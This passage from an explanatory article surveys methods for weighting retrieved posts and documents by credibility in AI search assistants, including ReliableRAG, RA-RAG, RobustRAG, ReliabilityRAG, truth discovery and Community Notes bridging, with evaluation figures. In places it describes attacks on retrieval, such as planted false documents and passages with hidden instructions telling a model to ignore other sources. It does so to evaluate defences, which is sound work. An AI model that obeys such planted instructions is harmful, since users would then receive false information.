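Even this modest result depended on accurate labels. The fakes had the lowest priors because the researchers had labelled them that way, but someone planting a fake on the real web would give it a respectable label. A fake that passed as peer-reviewed research would have a prior of 0.95 instead of 0.30, which would more than triple its score. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested fakes with falsely elevated labels and found them harder to suppress.

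An optional step in their system raises a document's prior if the documents most similar to it come from reliable sources:

new prior = old prior + 0.10 × Σ (similarity × neighbour's prior)

The sum covers the three nearest neighbours. This could help an unknown but accurate source, or a fake that closely imitates official advice. If all three neighbours are peer-reviewed and have a similarity of 0.9, an AI-generated fake's prior rises from 0.30 to about 0.56. In the experiment, the step's effect was small and mostly positive.

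The priors also penalize newcomers. A new clinic's website that the system can't classify gets 0.35, less than an anonymous user's post, and has to match a question about 2.6 times as well as a government page to rank above it. In principle, the clinic could earn a better score over time. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried adjusting the priors after each query, raising them for types of source that had supplied relevant documents. After ten queries, the prior for government had risen from 0.90 to 0.995, while those for blogs, users' posts, AI-generated text and unknown sources had not changed. None of these had reached the top five, so the system had no evidence for adjusting their priors, a problem that popularity rankings share.

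The adjustment also used the researchers' own list of correct documents, which no real search would have. The researchers suggest user engagement as one possible substitute, but that would bring popularity back into the ranking.

### Telling the model about its sources

A developer can also leave the ranking unchanged and give the model a description of each document's source. The description might note that a site has repeatedly failed fact-checks, or that a statement comes from the agency handling an emergency. Models already tend to favor institutions over unknown individuals when sources are named, and a description gives them a basis for weighing names they don't recognize.

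Ge and colleagues compared this method with filtering and weighting. They turned claims that fact-checkers had judged into yes-or-no questions, searched Google for each one and kept the questions for which the top ten pages contradicted each other. GPT-4 found such conflicts for 611 questions, and human annotators confirmed 287 of them. Three small models then answered the questions using the five most relevant paragraphs, each of at most 256 words. The credibility information came from Media Bias/Fact Check.

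About 80% of the correct answers were "no", so a program that always said no would be right about 80% of the time. When the researchers had the models judge each paragraph separately and take a majority vote, accuracy on the 611 questions was also about 80%, little better than always answering no. The F1 score used here is a fairer measure because it grades the "yes" and "no" answers separately and averages the two grades. On the 287 questions, the models scored as follows when they answered without reasoning first.

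| Use of credibility | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Filtering out sources with low credibility | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Weighting the ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Describing each source to the model | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

Describing the sources raised all three models' scores, but by less than three points. Filtering made almost no difference, and weighting lowered every score. Ge and colleagues suggest that weighting failed because the most credible pages didn't always contain the most useful evidence. They also point out that a model may need to see a misleading claim to recognize what an accurate source is refuting, and that a written description contains more information than a single number.

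When the models reasoned step by step, descriptions raised their scores by 0.6 to 4.5 points. Ge and colleagues report a ten-point gain for Llama on the larger set of questions, but their detailed results show a gain of at most about three points when the prompt type stays the same. The benefit seems real but modest, and stronger models might use the descriptions better.

To cover sites without a rating, the researchers had a model write a description of each publisher based on 42 Google searches. Another step sorted sites into high, medium or low credibility, and was correct for about 70% of sites with known ratings. Filtering with these additional ratings lowered F1 scores by two to four points compared with expert ratings alone. In one case, the generated description rated the site Tax Research UK as highly reliable, which led the model to a wrong answer about the British government's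 deficit.

Llama also made mistakes when it had good descriptions. When three sources with low credibility agreed and one authoritative source contradicted them, it often gave the answer of the three. A description may not be enough to protect an assistant from a viral claim that appears in several posts. Expert ratings also made little difference to four language researchers, who answered questions from the same collection and were right 49.5% of the time without any information about the sources and 50.3% of the time with the ratings, though the group was too small to show much.

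This experiment is only indirect evidence about search on X. Ge and colleagues left out claims that came from social media because a web search was less likely to find them. They also ranked pages by relevance, not engagement, so the results don't show how descriptions would compare with a ranking based on likes.

Descriptions also make a source's name more useful to an impostor. *Brand-as-Memory* warns that people could exploit how a model responds to a source's identity to make false content seem credible or to suppress accurate content. A developer should therefore attach the description to the account or web address that the search returned, not to a name in the text.

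### Changing how much attention the model pays

A score can also act inside the model. As a language model writes each word, *attention* weights determine how much each part of the context contributes. A program can reduce these weights for text from poor sources. In a simplified version, it multiplies each document's weight by its credibility and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new weight = weight × credibility ÷ Σ (weight × credibility)

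Suppose the model gives 60% of its attention to a rumour with a credibility of 0.2 and 40% to an agency's statement with a credibility of 0.9. Multiplying each share by its credibility gives 0.12 and 0.36, and rescaling these to total 100% cuts the rumour's share to 25% and raises the agency's to 75%. The model still reads both, which avoids the main drawback of a filter. But adjusting attention this way requires access to the model's internal workings, so xAI could do it for Grok but a developer using Grok through its API could not.

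Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, describe two forerunners from 2024. Credibility-aware generation trains a model to take account of credibility labels in its context, and CrAM adjusts attention without any further training. Both give one score to a whole document. ReliableRAG instead breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Walters Dam – is on – Pigeon River". A language model gives each statement a credibility score from 0 to 10, and the system combines this with relevance:

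reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

The researchers got the most balanced results with α at 0.4. If both scores use the same scale, this setting gives credibility 1.5 times the weight of relevance. The system selects the statements with the highest reliability and links them into chains that lead to an answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested all these methods on 1,000 questions from each of three collections, all of which require combining several facts from Wikipedia. For each question, a language model wrote three false documents supporting the same wrong answer. The researchers planted one of these documents in the main test and varied the number in further tests.

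On HotPotQA, one of the collections, Llama-3 gave exactly the expected answer to 49.9% of questions when the context had no false document. With a single false document and no defence, that fell to 19.3%.

The researchers then tested each defence with two kinds of scores. In the "ideal" setting, every Wikipedia document got a 10 and every planted one got a 1. In the other, a language model estimated the scores.

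| Defence (HotPotQA, Llama-3, one false document) | Right answers with ideal scores | Right answers with a model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out documents with low scores | – | 38.6% |
| Showing the scores to the model | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Adjusting attention (CrAM) | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG, better of two versions | 55.1% | 40.3% |

With ideal scores, all the methods recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. With a model's scores, every method that has results for both kinds of score did much worse, and ReliableRAG's lead over simply showing the scores shrank to about two points. On the other two collections, the lead was about four and six points. CrAM's accuracy dropped most, probably because wrong scores can make it direct attention towards the false document.

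ReliableRAG did worse on all three collections when a model's scores replaced the ideal ones. Its best results with any model fell from 55.1% to 40.3%, from 49.5% to 33.8%, and from 31.6% to 19.5%, a loss of between a quarter and two-fifths of the right answers. In the HotPotQA results, the change in scores mattered more than the choice of method, so a developer might gain more from better scores than from a better way of using them.

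Credibility-aware generation answered only 5.8% of HotPotQA questions correctly, even with ideal credibility scores. Much of this was because answers had to match the expected text exactly, and the trained model tended to add long explanations. It was also based on Llama 2, which is older than the other models in the test.

The planted documents were easier to deal with than a real rumour would be. Using ideal scores amounts to labelling the false documents for the system, and nobody could do that for posts about a dam an hour after the first alarm. Even when the model produced its own scores, the questions were about settled facts, many of which it could have learned in training, whereas a new rumour would not have been in its training data.

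Scoring individual statements has one advantage over scoring sources. In one test, a version of ReliableRAG got slightly more answers right as the number of planted documents increased, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that it was picking out true statements from documents that were false overall. The same approach could in principle separate the real footage of the Nepal flood from the fake clip joined to it, although the experiment used only text.

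### Reordering posts that likes have ranked

The tests described so far compare credibility with relevance. In *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026) start with posts ranked by likes and ask how much credibility they can add without disturbing that order too much. The term *Pareto optimal* in the title describes a compromise in which neither aim can improve without a loss to the other. They score each post instead of its author, so a post from an account with no record can still get a high score.

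The score comes mainly from Community Notes, where a note can label a post misleading or not misleading. Bayiz and colleagues count each "helpful" rating as a vote for the note's verdict and each "unhelpful" rating as a vote against it. GPT-4o also judges the post, using news articles where it can, and its verdict counts as ten votes. A post's credibility is the share of these votes for "not misleading".

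Suppose a note calls a post misleading, 24 people find the note helpful and six don't, and GPT-4o, whose judgement counts as 10 votes, disagrees with the note. The post has 6 + 10 = 16 votes in its favour out of 40, for a credibility of 0.40. Without GPT-4o, it would be 0.20. The method assumes that anyone who finds a note unhelpful believes the post, although some may only dislike the note's source or tone. Every vote also has the same weight, so a large group of partisans could decide the result.

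The system then looks for the order that minimizes

α × distance − Σ *q* × credibility

Here *q* is the chance that a reader reaches a given position, and the distance is the total number of places the posts have moved. A larger α keeps the order closer to the original and gives credibility less influence. For example, suppose the top post has a credibility of 0.1 and the next has 0.9, and the chances of reaching them are 0.8 and 0.64. The sum is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.656. Swapping the posts raises it to 0.784, a gain of 0.128, but moves each post one place, for a distance of 2. The system therefore makes the swap if 2α is less than 0.128, that is, if α is below 0.064.

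To test this, the researchers built 500 artificial feeds for each year from 2021 to 2024, using posts from X with Community Notes data. Each feed contained the 50 most-liked posts out of 100 from around the same time. Their method came within 7% of the best possible compromise between likes and credibility, and within 4% for readers who look at only about five posts. It used only the order of the posts, not the scores that produced it, so an assistant could apply it to X's search results without X's cooperation.

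These percentages show that the method solves the mathematical problem well, but not that readers would see fewer falsehoods. The researchers measured the improvement with the same credibility scores they had used to reorder the posts, so promoting a post with a mistakenly high score would count as an improvement. They checked GPT-4o's verdicts against PolitiFact's ratings of 1,165 claims and got an F1 score of 79%, but they did not test the feeds on real users. Every post in the test had Community Notes data, which most posts on X do not.

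The method's usefulness to an assistant depends on how many posts the search returns. Reordering 50 posts can't recover a post that ranked below the cutoff. If the assistant fetched all 500 candidates, it would have the engineer's post, but probably no notes on it. The score would then depend entirely on GPT-4o's comparison of the post with the news. At four o'clock in Newport, news reports said the dam had failed, so GPT-4o would probably have marked the engineer's post as misleading.

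## Weighting claims by independent and cross-group agreement

Most accounts on X have no reliability rating, but ranking methods can instead use the support for each claim. Counting supporters would bring popularity back into the ranking, so these methods give weight only to certain kinds of agreement. Some use *corroboration*, which is support from sources that did not copy the claim from one another. Others use *bridging*, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree.

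### Learning which sources to trust from their claims

A source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. Computer scientists call the attempt to work out both at once *truth discovery*. The program starts by guessing a reliability weight for each source, usually the same for all of them. It uses the weights to decide how much to believe each claim, then uses those beliefs to update the weights. It repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.

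Suppose five accounts in Newport each answer three questions: whether the dam has failed, whether the river road is open, and where the shelter is. Accounts A and B write their own posts and get everything right. Account C is wrong about the dam and the road but right about the shelter, and accounts D and E copy C. In a simple version of truth discovery, the program uses two rules:

confidence in an answer = total weight of the accounts that give it ÷ total weight of all the accounts

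new weight of an account = average confidence in its answers

All the weights start at 1, so in the first round the claim that the dam has failed gets three votes out of five, or 60%. C's answer about the road also gets 60%, and all five accounts agree about the shelter. C's new weight is therefore (0.6 + 0.6 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.73, while A's is (0.4 + 0.4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.60. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with C, D and E counted as one account.

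| | Copies counted separately | Copies counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: confidence that the dam has failed | 60% | 33% |
| Weight of A and of B | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Weight of C | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Round 2: confidence that the dam has failed | 65% | 26% |
| Weight of A and of B | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Weight of C | 0.76 | 0.51 |

When the program counts the copies separately, its confidence in the false claim rises and its trust in the accurate accounts falls with every round. A simple vote would make the same mistake about the dam, but it would not damage A's and B's reputations for later questions. When the program counts the copies as one, the same two rules lead it towards the truth.

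Shared mistakes are the best clue to copying. Accurate sources agree because there is only one right answer, but two sources that work separately seldom make the same error. If each is wrong 20% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong answers, they will give the same wrong answer to only 0.4% of questions. On yes-or-no questions the figure rises to 4%, because there is only one wrong answer. One shared mistake about whether a dam has failed is therefore weak evidence of copying, and a program would need to compare many posts by the same accounts. Identical wording or a shared photograph would be further evidence.

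### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Researchers at Google applied truth discovery to a large part of the web. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, started with 2.8 billion statements that software had extracted from web pages, such as "Barack Obama – nationality – USA". They defined a source's accuracy, *A*, as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. If a fact has one true value and *n* possible false ones, the model assumes that

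probability that the source gives the true value = *A*

probability that it gives a particular false value = (1 − *A*) ÷ *n*

Every source starts with a default accuracy of 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, such a source is four times as likely to give an answer when it is true as when it is false, so each source multiplies the odds of its answer by four. If three accounts say that a dam has failed and two say that it hasn't, the model's odds of failure would be 4 to 1. This calculation assumes that the sources are independent. If the three accounts are copies of one another, they should count as one, and the odds become 4 to 1 that the dam hasn't failed.

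The software's reading mistakes were a bigger problem than false statements on the pages. In an example by Dong and colleagues, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two say Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs read the pages, and together they report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. The model therefore also estimates each program's reliability, so that a page doesn't lose trust because a program misread it. An assistant that uses a language model to pull claims out of posts would need a similar safeguard, since the language model might take a joke literally.

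Across 2,000 randomly chosen sites, the resulting accuracy scores were nearly unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominent a page is in the web's network of links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also took 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and checked ten statements from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, but only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

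Truth discovery doesn't need a list of trusted sources, but it works considerably better when it starts from a trusted set of facts. Basing the initial accuracy estimates on Freebase, an existing database of facts, instead of setting them to 0.8 cut the model's average squared error from 0.105 to 0.054.

The method also needs enough statements from each source to judge its accuracy. The software found only one statement on each of more than a billion pages, so Dong and colleagues pooled the statements from small pages on the same site. Some sites earned high scores with trivial facts, such as a site about Hindi films that correctly gave the films' language as Hindi. They say that detecting copies among billions of sources remained unsolved, and they did not test the scores in a language model's search.

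### Cross-checking the sources an assistant retrieves

RA-RAG brings truth discovery into retrieval. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, keep each source's documents separate, where a source can be a news site or a single social media account. Before the system goes into use, they put a set of test questions to a language model, once for each source, and the model may use only that source's documents. It answers "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. The system groups answers with the same meaning and takes a weighted vote. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out the "I don't know" answers. The system converts this share into a voting weight:

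weight = number of sources × reliability − 1

With five sources, a source that matches 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.5, and one that matches 20% of the time gets 0. The system then alternates between recalculating the votes and the weights, as before. When a user asks a question, it consults the four most reliable sources with relevant information.

For the main test, the researchers built nine artificial sources from questions with known answers. Some gave true information 90% of the time and the others only 10%. The table shows how often Llama 3, a small open-weight model, answered correctly on one collection of questions. It got 25% right without any documents.

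| Mostly false sources, out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 50% | 69% | 72% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a version that knew each source's true reliability. Cross-checking could find the two honest sources among seven mostly false ones because the test made false answers unlikely to match. Each time a source gave false information, the test picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so two false sources would agree only about one time in nine, while the honest sources usually agreed with each other.

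People who spread a viral falsehood all give the same wrong answer. If the seven false sources had copied one lie, cross-checking would have counted their agreement in their favor, as it did for C, D and E. Hwang and colleagues generated every source independently, so we can't tell from their results how RA-RAG would handle copying.

The researchers also tested the reliability estimates on real claims by two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news. For the X account, they checked 244 posts from the first two weeks of January 2025 by hand and found that 73.8% were true. RA-RAG compared the posts with Google News results and estimated 66.0%. Its verdicts on individual posts were right 79.5% of the time, about six points better than assuming that every post was true. For the politicians, 93% to 95% of its verdicts were right. The researchers attribute this higher accuracy to there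 being much more published material about politicians' claims.

An assistant could use such reliability estimates for accounts that post often and make claims that others also cover. But an account's reliability can change suddenly, for example if somebody hacks the account, and the estimate would then be out of date until the system recalculated it.

### Limiting what a few bad documents can do

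Other methods assume that most of the retrieved documents are sound and limit the influence of the rest, without trying to learn which sources are reliable. In an ordinary system, the model reads all the documents together, so one document can change how it treats the others, for example through a hidden instruction to ignore them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. The keyword version then counts the words in those answers, keeps the ones that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them.

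The separation allows a mathematical guarantee. In the simplest case, each passage produces one vote for an answer. If the winning answer leads by more votes than the number of bad passages an attacker can add, nothing in those passages can change the result. Two accurate posts that agree would be safe against one false post, but not against two.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on questions about recent news, using ten passages for each. With the small model Mistral-7B, the keyword version got 71% right when nobody interfered, and they could guarantee a right answer to 38% whatever an attacker wrote in one of the passages. In actual attacks, a planted passage with hidden instructions reduced an ordinary system's accuracy to 5%, but RobustRAG still got 72% right. The guarantee weakens as the number of bad passages rises, and it disappears at five out of ten.

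*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but it looks for contradictions between the answers instead of words they share. A second model checks every pair of answers, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents. The first model then reads those documents in full, so less information is lost than when only keywords are kept.

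Their tests used the same news questions, with ten documents per question. When the top document contained hidden instructions, Mistral-7B answered 68% of questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG, 53% with RobustRAG and 49% with no defence. When four of the ten documents were bad, ReliabilityRAG got about 52% right and RobustRAG about 26%. The difference was also large for longer answers, even without an attack. Short biographies scored 73.5 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 58.6 with RobustRAG.

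RobustRAG also did badly in Hwang and colleagues' test. When seven of the nine sources were mostly false, it got only 20% right, less than the model got without any documents. That test breaks RobustRAG's assumption that good passages outnumber bad ones, so the result mostly confirms that the assumption matters. In both comparisons, the researchers were testing a rival to their own method.

The main problem with ReliabilityRAG for an assistant that searches X is that it treats a high rank as a sign of reliability. Shen and colleagues designed it for web search engines, whose developers have spent decades making it hard for dishonest pages to reach the top. A ranking by likes gives no such protection. Suppose the two most-liked posts falsely say that the dam has failed, and the next two say that it is standing. The two sets are the same size, so the system keeps the higher-ranked, false pair.

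The version for longer lists relies on rank even more. It repeatedly draws two documents at random from a list of 50, has the model answer from each pair, and looks for the largest group of answers that agree. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, so the top document is about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last. The researchers planted one bad document at different ranks and recorded how often the system ended up using it.

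| Rank of the bad document | How often the system used it |
|---|---|
| 1st | 61.4% |
| 25th | 12.3% |
| 50th | 0.8% |

The method protects least at the top of the list, which is where a viral falsehood would usually be if the list were sorted by likes. A developer could use a different ranking, such as one based on estimated reliability, and the system accepts reliability scores in place of rank.

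Both systems count documents rather than independent sources. Ten reposts of one rumour give ten matching answers and no contradictions, so RobustRAG would keep the rumour's keywords and ReliabilityRAG would keep every copy.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, where volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and fits a model that predicts each one:

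predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is the same for every rating, while the rater intercept is higher for people who rate most notes generously. The two factors, one for the rater and one for the note, represent viewpoint. The model infers each rater's factor from which notes they have liked and disliked; X doesn't ask raters about their politics. In practice, people with negative factors tend to rate like the left and people with positive factors like the right. When a rater's factor and a note's factor have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating.

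The note intercept is the approval left after the model accounts for everything else. In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.5, all rater intercepts are 0, and the rater factors are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | Helpful (1) | Not helpful (0) | −0.5 | 0 |
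| Note B | Helpful (1) | Helpful (1) | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a right-leaning one. Viewpoint explains all the ratings, so the note's intercept is zero. The intercept would still be zero if 90 left-leaning people and ten right-leaning people had rated the note, even though 90% of the ratings would then be favourable. Viewpoint can't explain why both sides liked note B, so the model gives that note a positive intercept. X uses the intercept as a note's helpfulness score and shows the note publicly when the score passes a threshold.

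The model also pulls every note's intercept towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this. Note B got only "helpful" ratings from both sides. If the penalty for a large intercept had a strength of 5, an invented figure, such a note's intercept would be 0.5 × *n* ÷ (*n* + 5) after *n* ratings, or 0.25 after five ratings and 0.45 after 50. The penalty prevents a few early raters from getting a note displayed, but it also delays good notes.

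A group large enough to raise a post's ranking with likes can't easily do the same for a note, because the model attributes the group's approval to its viewpoint. The group could try to disguise itself by first building a record of rating notes the way the other side does, but that takes more effort than buying likes.

### Tests of Community Notes

Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that posts got fewer reposts and likes once they had a visible note. This would help an assistant that ranks by engagement a little, because a false post's engagement grows more slowly once it has a note.

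But X displays notes on few posts, only 3.3% of those in Wack and Warren's sample. This is mainly because notes lack verdicts, rather than because too few are written. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 8.9% of the notes written by people. Another 4.1% got a negative verdict, and most of the rest were still waiting for one.

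X has let AI programs write notes since September 2025, but people still rate them. The R Street Institute found that 24 AI accounts had written 31,464 notes, and X displayed 18.0% of them, about twice the human rate. The gap was larger on political subjects, where X displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes. When raters reached a verdict, they found 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Raters praised the AI notes for addressing the claim and citing good sources. Their most common complaint was that a note wasn't needed, often because the program had fact-checked a joke.

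The 88.8% success rate overstates how well the AI notes win agreement, because the institute left out notes blocked by X's filter, which stops notes whose support comes mostly from one side. About 22,500 AI notes were waiting for a verdict, and the institute counted only 7,040 of them as short of ratings. If the filter blocked the rest, it stopped about 15,500 notes, nearly half of everything the AI accounts wrote. Counting blocked notes as failures would then lower the AI success rate to about 26%, and the human rate would fall too.

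People and programs also choose different posts to write about, which makes their overall rates hard to compare. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, therefore ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, the opposite of the R Street Institute's result.

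Timing may explain much of that. AI writers can see a post only after enough users have flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, so the model pulled the AI notes' scores further towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes better ratings, though the advantage was smallest on the right. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time.

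All of these comparisons measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was true. In October 2025 an AI account drafted a note saying that a television clip of a protest in Boston dated from 2017, but the Columbia Journalism Review reports that the clip was new. Raters never approved the note, so the bridging system worked as intended, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it. A search tool that treated draft notes as evidence would make the same mistake.

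Writing notes with AI also makes them less independent of the assistants that read them. Li and Bakker's program used Grok to search X and the web for evidence, and about 2.6% of the human notes they studied cited Grok directly. Grok also cites Community Notes, as it did for the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport. If Grok retrieves a false claim, a note repeats it, and raters on both sides approve the note, Grok may later cite the note as confirmation. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all notes, according to an Indicator report that Li and Bakker cite.

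### Agreement about news outlets

People from different groups can also rate sources instead of individual claims. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites, including mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published fabricated stories. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than the other two kinds. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

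The ratings did much better than likes do, probably because the researchers asked everyone the same question about trust and weighted the two parties equally, however many members of each answered. The ratings also relied on people distrusting names they didn't know. When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from people unfamiliar with a site, the results became much worse. Distrusting unfamiliar names helps against fabricated news sites, but it would count against a good local newspaper, and even more against an engineer with a dozen followers.

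A system can also estimate a site's reliability from the political mix of its visitors, without asking for ratings. Bhadani and colleagues (2022), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, used browsing records from 6,890 Americans whose political leanings they knew. Sites with politically mixed audiences tended to have higher journalistic standards, as judged by experts, than sites whose visitors mostly shared one view. When the researchers added audience diversity to a program that recommends websites, its recommendations became more trustworthy, especially for people who had visited the most unreliable sites, and remained relevant to users' interests.

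A ranker for posts could copy this by measuring how varied the people who liked a post are, instead of counting them. X already estimates the viewpoints of people who rate notes. But a joke or a dramatic video can attract people of all political views, so a mixed audience is probably better evidence about a news site's habits than about one post.

Of these methods, only RA-RAG, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG have been tested inside a language model's retrieval. Those tests used web pages, news results or artificial sources, not posts ranked by engagement. Google's researchers tested Knowledge-Based Trust on extracted facts. The evidence for Community Notes comes from a social network's feed, the evidence for public ratings of outlets comes from surveys, and the evidence for audience diversity comes from website recommendations. Bayiz and colleagues came closest to connecting these two lines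 of work when they used ratings of notes to reorder posts, but no language model read the results.

### When agreement comes late or is wrong

Agreement takes time to form. The R Street Institute found that notes that got a verdict waited a median of about six hours for it, and one in ten took nearly two days. In Newport, the state corrected the mayor's announcement after about an hour, so a typical note on the false alarm would have appeared long after the correction. Methods that compare retrieved documents are faster. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval, which might add a second or two to an answer. But these methods also need several sources to have published something, which may not happen in the first minutes.

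Different groups can also share a false belief. Bridging removes approval that comes from political viewpoint, but people can believe a false flood warning whatever their politics. At four o'clock in Newport, people on the left and the right would have agreed that the dam had failed, and a note wrongly correcting the engineer could have received a high intercept. Bridging is therefore most useful for claims that one side wants to believe, and protects much less against an honest mistake by an official source. Voters who all rely on that source don't meet Condorcet's condition of independence, whether they are all from one party or evenly divided.

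Bridging can also suppress true statements. If one party rejects a well-supported finding, an accurate note about it may never get enough support from both sides. X's filter would then exclude the note as it would a partisan falsehood, and an assistant that ranked by bridging would tend to leave it out. The assistant could then appear balanced because it avoided the most disputed questions.

Any method that counts agreement is likely to reject a correct claim that only one source makes. With the settings in Xiang and colleagues' main test, if all ten passages produce an answer, RobustRAG drops any keyword that appears in only one answer. If nine posts said that the dam had failed, RobustRAG would drop the keyword "sound" from the engineer's post before the model wrote its final answer. ReliabilityRAG would drop the engineer's whole post because it contradicts the other nine.

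RA-RAG can let one source with a good record outweigh several others. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, six sources were asked when a television series would return. Two gave the wrong date, one gave the right date and three gave no date. The system had estimated the reliability of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and of the correct one at 0.89. With six sources, these estimates become weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the right date won by 4.34 to 1.48. An engineer who had posted regularly about river levels could outweigh several other accounts in the same way, but an eyewitness at the dam with a new account could not.

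Detecting copies would help the engineer more. Some or all of the weather service, the mayor and the broadcaster may have relied on the same mistaken report. A program that detected this would weigh one report against the engineer's observation, instead of three. The weather service's warning offered at least one clue, because it named the dam operator as its source.
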